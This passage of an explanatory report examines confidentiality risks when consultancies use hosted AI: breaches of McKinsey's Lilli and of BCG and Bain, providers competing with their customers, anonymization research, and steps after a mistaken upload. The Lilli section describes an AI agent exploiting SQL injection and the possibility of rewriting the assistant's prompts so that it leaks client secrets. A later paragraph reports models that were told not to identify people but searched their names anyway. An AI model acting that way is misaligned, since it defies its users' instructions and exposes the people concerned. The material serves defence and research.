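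The second arrangement is now common. OpenAI's head of partner programmes said that McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain were "getting deep with us", as Haranas (2026) reports in *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*. In 2025 OpenAI gave McKinsey a trophy for using 100 billion tokens, according to Consultancy.uk's *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files*. That is roughly 75 billion words, though the total doesn't show how much of the text came from clients. A company that refuses to deal with AI providers but hires a large consultancy may still be using them indirectly.

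### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

In February 2026, a security start-up called CodeWall broke into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI assistant. McKinsey's consultants sent Lilli more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall sells automated security tests, so it gains from a dramatic story. Its founder, Paul Price, described himself as its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

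CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the attack, which an AI agent carried out on 28 February without a password. The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which other programs send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these saved users' searches in the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database commands, so the agent could put its own commands into a field name. This is a form of SQL injection, which programmers have known about since the 1990s. The error messages revealed a little more with each attempt, and after fifteen attempts the agent began to receive live data. Price told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in AI use.

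CodeWall reported that the agent could read and change the entire production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 95 sets of instructions and settings for Lilli's models. By combining the first flaw with another, the agent could also read individual employees' search histories, which might reveal what they were working on for a client.

#### What the agent saw

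Accounts differ on whether the agent gained access to the files or only saw their names. CodeWall's post lists 728,000 files, including 93,000 Excel spreadsheets, and Wharton describes them as confidential files that the agent gained access to. The Financial Times reported only that CodeWall had seen a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall said its agent had automatically stopped trying to open files once it discovered the problems. The agent probably saw the names, but there is no public evidence that it opened the files.

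The figure of 46.5 million messages is likewise a count of what the agent could have read, and nobody has shown how many it did read. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian makes this distinction in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026). He notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that its figures may be counts of database rows. He still finds the weakness credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged it.

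#### The repair and McKinsey's statement

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development site offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the text before publication, so the firm had a chance to object to the figures but didn't necessarily endorse them.

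McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) confirms the vulnerability and reports that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised outsider.

Both accounts can be true if the agent could have read everything but looked at only a few rows. The statement is good evidence that CodeWall's test did clients little harm, but weaker evidence that nobody had got in before CodeWall, because Lilli had been running for more than two years and McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw. McKinsey hasn't published how long the flaw existed or how far back the investigators' records went.

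#### Where the two risks met

Lilli's instructions were in the same database, and the agent could have changed them. An attacker could have rewritten them to make Lilli include confidential details in its answers, and consultants might then have pasted one client's secrets into a document for another. Keeping the two clients' teams apart wouldn't prevent this if both used the altered tool. CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no trace, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some organisations log database changes.

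Lilli also relied on outside AI companies. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack in early 2025 that the firm used OpenAI's models to index its knowledge and a Cohere model to rank search results. CodeWall reported finding 1.1 million files and 217,000 messages that passed through outside AI services.

McKinsey caused the known failure by leaving its own software open, and neither OpenAI nor Cohere was responsible. But without an AI assistant, McKinsey would not have had 46.5 million stored chats for anyone to find. Using AI can therefore increase a client's risk even when the AI provider keeps all its promises.

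#### BCG and Bain

CodeWall then tested McKinsey's two closest competitors. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint that let anyone query 3.17 trillion database rows without logging in. Most of this was data BCG had licensed from other companies, such as job histories and pay, so the row count is a poor measure of how much confidential client information was exposed. But the database also linked 399 employees to the consulting cases they worked on. BCG fixed the problem within 48 hours.

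Bain's case is more directly relevant to hosted AI. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent found a username and password in a file on the public website of Pyxis, a Bain platform for studying competitors. This login helped the agent reach 9,989 AI conversations, including some by employees of Bain's clients. One of these employees had asked how many customers a named company had lost to another.

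Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the scope and said that Pyxis was separate from its core client systems and held no proprietary data, according to Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*. Even if Bain bought all the sales data from outside suppliers, a competitor could still learn from a restaurant chain's questions which markets the chain was worried about. A single password gave access to questions from several companies, including some that were asking about each other.

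### The provider as a possible rival

Some AI providers now sell consulting, and some sell products that compete with their customers' products.

#### Consulting by AI companies

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers inside other businesses to connect OpenAI's models to their data and daily work. OpenAI controls the company, which started with more than $4 billion. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 specialists in this work. McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini are among the investors, so consultancies partly own a company that may compete with them. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that the Deployment Company was buying another services firm in July.

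Anthropic formed a similar firm, Ode, with the investment companies Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

These engineers weaken the argument that no adviser moves on to a rival's project. An engineer who has redesigned one manufacturer's purchasing could do the same for its competitor a year later. OpenAI expects the Deployment Company to find "the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations, much as a consultancy sells best practices. Engineers placed with customers also feed lessons back into their company's models and products, according to Artificial Intelligencer's *The secret weapon in enterprise AI*.

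The lessons a provider's engineers take from a customer's project can be general, such as that invoice checks need a human review step. But a ban on training models with the customer's files doesn't restrict what the engineers remember. A company that hires them should therefore negotiate the same terms it would demand from a consultancy, including who may work for its competitors and how soon.

#### Products that compete with customers

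In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Design, which seemed to compete with the design software company Figma. Konrad (2026) reported that Mike Krieger, who helped lead the team behind it, had formally left Figma's board three days earlier. Directors learn a company's plans at board meetings, so this was a conventional conflict of interest, unrelated to prompts sent to an AI service. Konrad reported no evidence that Krieger passed anything on.

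According to Tech Brew, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it expected its future products to replace software from companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, has accused Anthropic of watching where its customers create value and then entering those markets. His examples include Claude Code and Claude Legal, according to a Chinese article, 鲍's *Palantir喊出“忍无可忍”的背后*. The same article quotes similar accusations from Alex Karp, who admits that he isn't neutral. He heads Palantir, which sells software that sits between AI models and business customers.

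These launches show that providers compete with their customers, but not that they used those customers' confidential material. Anyone can see that programmers pay for AI coding tools, and a provider can learn from its own sales figures which kinds of customer are growing without reading any prompts.

A provider can also harm customers without using their data. In 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool, while OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf. Even if its secrets were safe, Windsurf had to find other ways to offer Claude to its users.

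#### What the terms allow

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) describes a wider danger, that providers will learn their customers' business and then compete with them. It argues that providers have a strong incentive to do this, but accepts that it is unclear whether any of them does.

OpenAI's business agreement forbids it to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they agree. Anthropic's forbids it to train models on its customers' content. Dinneen and Vagle think both promises leave gaps. A provider might, for example, use customers' material to build a test for its models, or keep a summary that the customer never sees. Fish (2026) adds in *Alex Karp was right* that the agreements cover inputs and outputs but don't settle who owns the reasoning text a model generates in between. For the cost report, that text could repeat many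 of the manufacturer's figures.

These gaps are narrower than the clauses on training alone suggest. If Anthropic used the manufacturer's prices to build a rival product, it would probably breach its confidentiality clause even if no model trained on them. The clause gives less certain protection to usage patterns, such as a sudden rise in questions about closing factories.

Dinneen and Vagle suggest that the contract list what the provider may do with the material, forbid everything else, and define customer content to include anything derived from that content. A large customer might get such a clause. But Anthropic's standard terms don't bar the company from entering its customers' markets, though they do bar customers from using its services to build competing products.

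The current promises could also change. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had entered on a test page for its API, after telling them it might do so. The following year, it made not training on API data the default. Dinneen and Vagle worry that a provider with no close competitor could require customers to accept weaker terms to use its best model. Competition reduces that risk. For example, OpenAI offered zero data retention after Anthropic had restricted it.

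#### Proof of misuse, and who could investigate

There is no publicly proven case of a major AI provider secretly using a business customer's material to compete with that customer, so their known record is better than that of the consultancies and accounting firms in the documented scandals. This is some evidence of good behaviour, but not strong evidence, because providers have sold these services for only a few years and misuse can stay hidden for longer, as it did at PwC. Customers would also find a breach very hard to notice, since only the provider knows what it trains on.

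A customer that suspected misuse would have trouble winning in court. It would have to identify a specific trade secret, but the provider may have gained most from thousands of prompts that are unremarkable on their own. Dinneen and Vagle also see little help in US competition law, because a new competitor normally increases competition. The EU has dealt with a similar problem outside AI. After the European Commission investigated whether Amazon used other sellers' private sales data to compete with them, Amazon promised to stop using such data.

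Privacy regulators may have more power to find out what a provider does with its data. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded records from OpenAI in an inquiry that covered its privacy and security practices. In January 2024, the Commission's staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that breaking promises to business customers about their data could be illegal. The staff noted that the Commission had made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. Losing a model could cost a provider far more than damages capped at a year's fees. Neither the inquiry nor the warning established that a provider had misused a business customer's files.

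### An expected-loss comparison

Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose the manufacturer would lose €5 million if a competitor obtained and used the cost report. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| How the competitor gets the report | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at the consultancy passes it on | 1 in 500 | €10,000 |
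| Someone breaks into the consultancy's systems | 1 in 10,000 | €500 |
| The provider misuses it | 1 in 100,000 | €50 |
| Someone breaks into the provider's systems | 1 in 10,000 | €500 |

With these numbers, the consultancy's expected loss is €10,500, about 19 times the provider's €550. Almost all the difference comes from the chance that a consultant passes the report on. If that chance is 1 in 50,000 rather than 1 in 500, the consultancy's expected loss falls to €600, about the same as the provider's. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the known scandals and the studies of shared advisers don't provide enough evidence to decide.

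That unknown chance matters if the manufacturer is choosing between a consultancy and an AI service. The consultant who already has the report can ignore that chance when deciding whether to upload it, because the manufacturer bears the consultancy's risk either way. She needs to compare the extra €550 with what the upload is worth.

If the AI service saves her five hours at €200 an hour, the upload is worth €1,000 and looks reasonable. But if the chance that a break-in at the provider gives a competitor the report is 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the extra expected loss rises to €1,050 and the upload is no longer worthwhile. Her decision therefore depends mainly on the chance that a stored copy leaks from the provider and reaches someone who can use it. No provider publishes that figure, but she can lower it by choosing zero data retention or removing the supplier prices before uploading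 the report.

The consultancy may also keep the €1,000 while the manufacturer bears most of the €550. An upload can then be profitable for the consultancy even when it leaves the two companies worse off overall, which is one reason to let the client decide.

Expected loss also doesn't show how many clients a single failure can affect. Suppose the consultancy uploads similar reports for 100 clients. If the reports could only leak separately, there would be roughly a 1 in 100 chance of a client losing €5 million. If one break-in at the provider would expose all the reports, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of the clients losing €500 million in total. The expected loss is €50,000 either way, but the consultancy might survive a claim for €5 million and would probably not survive one for €500 million.

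## Deciding what may be sent, and what to do after a mistake

A consultant can settle most upload decisions by answering six questions in order, without knowing the chance that a stored copy will leak, which nobody can calculate. If an answer rules out sending the material as it stands, she may be able to continue after getting permission, switching accounts or cutting the document down.

| Question | When to stop |
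|---|---|
| Whose material is it? | She can't name everyone who has rights in it, or doesn't know the terms on which she received it |
| Do they and the rules permit the disclosure? | An agreement, a professional rule or privacy law excludes the provider, or requires a consent she doesn't have |
| Which account will she use? | The material isn't public and the account is a personal one |
| What will the service store? | A copy could outlast a deletion deadline or end up somewhere the agreement doesn't allow |
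| What else can the assistant reach? | It has access to mail, files or web search that the task doesn't need |
| How bad would exposure be? | A single leak could do more harm than the client has knowingly accepted |

Checking permission first saves work. If an agreement prohibits sharing a document with any AI provider, an account with better terms doesn't change that, so there is no point in comparing storage periods.

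### The acquisition file

Suppose a buyer is in secret talks to acquire a manufacturer listed on a European stock exchange and hires the consultant to value it. Her folder contains a market report that anyone can download, the manufacturer's unpublished accounts, a list of its 900 employees, and a memo from the buyer's lawyers on whether competition authorities might block the deal.

In this invented example, the manufacturer supplied the accounts and the staff list under a non-disclosure agreement with the buyer. The agreement lets the buyer's advisers use suppliers that owe equivalent duties of confidentiality. If the talks fail, everyone must destroy all copies within 14 days.

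The buyer is her client, but it can decide alone about only one of the three confidential documents, the memo. The accounts and the staff list belong to the manufacturer, and the 900 people on the list have rights of their own.

The agreement allows her to give the accounts to a provider under a business plan, but not to upload them through a personal account whose terms contain no duty of confidentiality. A business plan alone isn't enough for the staff list, because the manufacturer hasn't authorised an AI provider to process its employees' data, and she doesn't need their names to work out what the workforce costs. The buyer's lawyers should decide whether to send the memo, since the courts haven't settled how a business account affects privilege.

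An ordinary business plan is unsuitable for the accounts, because a log kept for 30 days could still exist after the 14-day deadline. Zero data retention avoids this, except where its exceptions apply. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks under that arrangement, though these are not the accounts themselves.

Even a question about the market report can reveal the deal, for example if she names the company and asks, "Does this support paying €400 million for it?" Web search could also pass the name to another service. She can ask for the report's growth forecasts instead.

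News of the talks could move the manufacturer's share price within minutes, and anyone who saw it early could trade on it. Such news could leak even from a business product. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a widely used workplace program. Even with zero data retention, the consultant should therefore ask the buyer and the manufacturer to accept the remaining risk before she uploads the accounts.

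| Document | Consumer plan | Business plan with 30-day logs | Zero data retention | Model on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market report | Yes, with a neutral question | Yes, with a neutral question | Yes, with a neutral question | Yes |
| Unpublished accounts | No | No, because of the 14-day deadline | Yes, if both companies accept the exceptions and the risk | Yes, if the firm can delete its own copies in time |
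| Staff list | No | No | Only as totals for each site, on the same conditions as the accounts | Only without names and unnecessary columns |
| Lawyers' memo | No | Only if the buyer's lawyers agree | Only if the buyer's lawyers agree | Only if the buyer's lawyers agree |

She may not need to upload the staff list. She can describe its columns to the model, ask for a spreadsheet formula that calculates redundancy costs, and run the formula on her own computer, so the model never receives the rows. This works for many calculations, but not for a task that depends on the wording of a document, such as summarising the memo.

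### Removing names

*The Erosion Of Commercial Confidentiality By AI* (McDowall, 2026) gives the common advice to remove client names from prompts. This protects against a casual reader, but someone who obtains a leaked document can ask a language model to identify the client.

Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, tested this on 327 transcripts of earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with analysts. They masked the names of companies and people and the companies' stock market symbols. A model with 27 billion weights still gave the exact symbol for 66% of the transcripts, and the masked text didn't contain it in any of these cases. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports an easier test, in which models had to pick the company behind masked news from four candidates. Commercial models chose correctly in 62%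 to 74% of cases, against 28% for a guess made without reading the news. An open model was correct in only 32%.

These companies had public histories that the models could have learned in training, so a small private company would probably be harder to recognise. But the manufacturer is listed, and its unpublished accounts will normally repeat last year's figures for comparison. Anyone could match those figures to its published accounts, even if the consultant had removed its name.

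Removing enough detail to make a company unrecognisable can make the text useless. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a method in which a model masks a text, tests whether the company is still recognisable, and, if it is, paraphrases the text and tests again. The instructions require the model to remove the company's products and every mention of its industry. A consultant is unlikely to get a sensible valuation from a model if the text doesn't show what the company makes.

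People can be just as hard to anonymize. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, at $1 to $4 per profile, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most.

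Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, compared several defences against identification, using invented interviews that contained facts about real people. They used 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, so the results don't give the risk for an average document. Standard software that masks names, places and organisations lowered the models' average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. Replacing such details with false ones cut the average to 34.2%, but a consultant can't put false figures into the accounts of a company she is valuing.

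Rewriting by a model worked better in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), which used 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had identified. After standard masking, 26 to 40 of the people remained identifiable, depending on the attacking model. The researchers' own method looks for revealing combinations of details and rewrites only those passages. With this method, 0 to 7 people remained identifiable, and the rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers checked for.

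Open models small enough to run locally did this rewriting about as well as a commercial one, so a firm could clean a document on its own machines before sending it out. In the experiment, however, the open models ran on an outside service, and another model with web search had first listed the risky details. A firm keeping every step in-house would have to replace that search and might get worse results.

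Deleting columns from the staff list is more reliable than disguising them. Walther (2026), in *Can Texas Lawyers Upload Client Files to ChatGPT?*, cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postal code, date of birth and sex could identify 87% of the US population. The consultant can replace the 900 rows with the number of employees and total pay at each site, and combine any site that has only a few employees with another. These totals remain confidential under the agreement, but a leak would do the employees much less harm.

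### Customer-held keys and protected hardware

A firm that keeps its own logs and encryption keys under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also has to have its own staff deal with alerts about suspected misuse, as Help Net Security points out. A ten-person consultancy may have nobody to do that.

The keys protect only stored text. Some newer processors can also protect text while the model is processing it, through a technique called confidential computing. They encrypt a program's memory and keep the key inside the chip, so the cloud company's administrators can't simply read the prompt. Before sending anything, the customer's software gets a signed fingerprint of the running program from the chip and checks it against that of a version experts have inspected. Apple used a related design for Private Cloud Compute, the AI service for iPhones and Macs that it announced in 2024.

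The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that saves every prompt also has a valid fingerprint, so someone has to examine what the program does. People with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors.

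The company that runs the data centre has that physical access, but tampering with a server takes more effort and leaves more traces than opening a log, so protected hardware makes casual snooping much harder. Ordinary business plans don't guarantee protected hardware, and a firm that wants it has to ask whether the provider offers it for the model the firm plans to use.

### Running a model locally

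If the consultant's firm runs the model on its own machines, no AI provider receives the accounts. This requires an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. "Private AI" is a looser term. McDowall, for example, lists Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service among the options that guarantee information never leaves a company's servers, but that service runs on Microsoft's computers. An open-weight model is also a hosted AI service if the firm reaches it through a hosting company such as Fireworks AI.

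The cost depends mainly on how much memory the model needs. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to about 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The compressed model fits on a single powerful graphics card, with room left for a document of moderate length. One such card, Nvidia's 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 in January 2025, though shops often charged more. The firm also needs the rest of the computer and someone to maintain it.

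The largest open models, with around a trillion weights, take up about 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, so they need a server with several data-centre cards. Such a server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which makes sense for a large consultancy that uses it all day but not for work on a single acquisition file.

How much ability the firm gives up depends on the model and the task. In Wen and Li's tests, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash identified about as many people as the best commercial models they tried. Models that fit on one graphics card are generally weaker at long or difficult analysis. A small model may summarise the market report well but miss an inconsistency between two notes in the accounts. The consultant should first compare it with a hosted model on public accounts of similar difficulty.

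The firm still has other duties if it uses a local model. It needs a lawful basis for processing the staff list, and its own software may keep logs that the firm has to delete within the 14 days. The break-in at McKinsey showed that such logs need as much protection as any other store of client documents.

### Filters, connected tools and separate workspaces

A filter on outgoing text, such as data loss prevention software, can easily detect a column of national identity numbers in the staff list. It is much less likely to detect a sentence from the lawyers' memo that an employee has reworded. Rules broad enough to catch such a sentence will also block a lot of harmless work.

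Exceptions for senior people weaken filters too. ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, used ChatGPT while his department blocked it for other staff. The uploads set off security alerts and led to an internal review, but the alerts didn't stop the documents from reaching ChatGPT.

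Limits on connected tools work better than instructions to the model. Wen and Li told models not to identify the people in the interviews. In 37% of the answers that withheld the person's name, the model had retrieved it from the web. One answer named nobody, but the model had put the person's real name into two search queries. Telling an assistant not to mention the manufacturer therefore doesn't ensure that the name stays out of a search engine's records. The consultant should switch off web search when she works on the accounts.

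The firm should also give only the deal team access to the acquisition folder, so that its internal AI assistant can't show the files to anyone else. Bloomberg Law's *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a hypothetical intern who asks such an assistant about strategic priorities and receives a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes.

Keeping each client's workspace separate depends on the right settings. Walther explains that ChatGPT users can choose project-only memory only when they create a project, through a small control that is easy to overlook. If the consultant finds that she chose the default, she should create a new project for the acquisition and delete the old one, including its files.

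### What the employee can do alone

The consultant can decide not to upload something, remove columns, ask a neutral question, disconnect tools she doesn't need and start a separate project. She can also turn off model training in a personal account, but that doesn't make the account suitable for the confidential documents.

Only the firm can sign the provider's business terms, negotiate zero data retention, hold encryption keys, install filters and buy servers for a local model. It also has to obtain the clients' consent and remove people's access when they leave. The National Law Review recommends that companies list the kinds of information, such as source code and acquisition targets, that staff may not enter into outside tools, and have employees confirm in writing every year that they know the rules. For the acquisition file, a useful list would also name the tools staff may use for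 each kind of document.

Walther proposes that law firms build their own application on OpenAI's programming interface rather than rely on each lawyer to get every setting right. The application would ask for a case number and keep each case separate automatically. This would prevent many ordinary mistakes, but it would also create another system containing client material. A firm that can't test and maintain it is probably safer with a well-configured business subscription.

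### After a mistaken upload

In March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian disaster recovery agency, uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT without permission. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, with names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. Outside forensic analysts established that it concerned 2,031 people. The authority notified the state's privacy commissioner and offered to help those affected protect their identities. But the public learned of the upload only on 6 October, more than six months later (Dissent, 2025, *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*).

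If a colleague of the consultant uploads the whole acquisition folder to his personal ChatGPT account, he should tell the firm immediately, even if he thinks he can delete everything himself. If the folder contains a password or an API key, whoever manages the system it unlocks should replace it at once, without waiting for the other steps, because deleting the chat doesn't help if someone has already copied the password or key.

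The firm should then preserve evidence before anyone deletes the chat. Potomac Law's *Convenience to Compliance Crisis When Staff Feed Personal Data into AI* advises employers to identify the system involved and document every step of the response. In this case, the record should include:

- the exact files, the time of the upload, and the prompts and answers
- the account's email address and plan, and whether training and memory were on
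- any share links the colleague created and any tools he had connected

Screenshots of the chat can contain the same secrets as the files, so the firm should restrict access to the screenshots. If it expects a lawsuit, it should ask its lawyers before deleting anything. MoFo's *Do You Know What AI Tools Are Installed on Your Company's Systems?* warns that a company may have to hand over records from AI tools it never approved, in a lawsuit or when someone asks for their personal data. The 14-day deadline may conflict with a duty to preserve evidence, and the lawyers will have to resolve this with the manufacturer.

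The account details determine what the firm can do next. With a business plan, the firm's administrator may be able to find and delete the material and see who else opened it. With a personal account, the colleague has to delete the material himself, ideally with someone from the firm watching. He should first turn off training, in case the provider hasn't yet selected the chat for it, and then remove any share links. After that he can delete the chat, the copies in his file library, and any saved memories about the deal. Files he added to a project or a custom version of ChatGPT may remain until he deletes that project or version.

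Because the account is in the colleague's name, he should also ask OpenAI in writing to delete the files and not to use them for training. The request should identify the account, the file names and the upload time, and ask for confirmation. The firm shouldn't tell its client that the files are gone until it has that confirmation, which may never come, as Eindhoven found.

Meanwhile, the firm has to work out whom to tell. It should tell the buyer's lawyers about the memo the same day, because a delay could make it harder to argue that the buyer tried to protect its privilege. The agreement with the manufacturer may require the firm to give notice about the accounts, and because the manufacturer is listed, the lawyers should also check the stock market's rules on inside information. Sending the staff list was probably a personal data breach, and the 72 hours for telling a European regulator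 may already have started. The firm shouldn't spend that time waiting for OpenAI to reply.

In the following weeks, the firm should look for the cause. The New South Wales authority limited manual downloads from the system that held its grant applications and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. Limiting downloads is especially useful because it also prevents someone from emailing the same spreadsheet to the wrong person. The consultancy could do the same by keeping the staff list in the secure online folder the manufacturer provided, where the deal team can read it but not download it.

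### What deletion doesn't undo

Deleting the chat doesn't affect models already trained on the files, copies the provider must keep under a court order, or anything that has already reached an outside tool, a search engine or another person. Copies in safety logs and backups may also remain for a time. Deletion can't reverse a breach of the agreement or cancel a duty to notify someone, but it may reduce the harm, so it's worth deleting the chat quickly and recording when that was done.

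The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that anyone outside gained access to the flood victims' data or published it, and it considers the risk of misuse low. But an entry published in its breach register on 26 March 2026, a year after the upload, listed the information's period of availability as "Ongoing".
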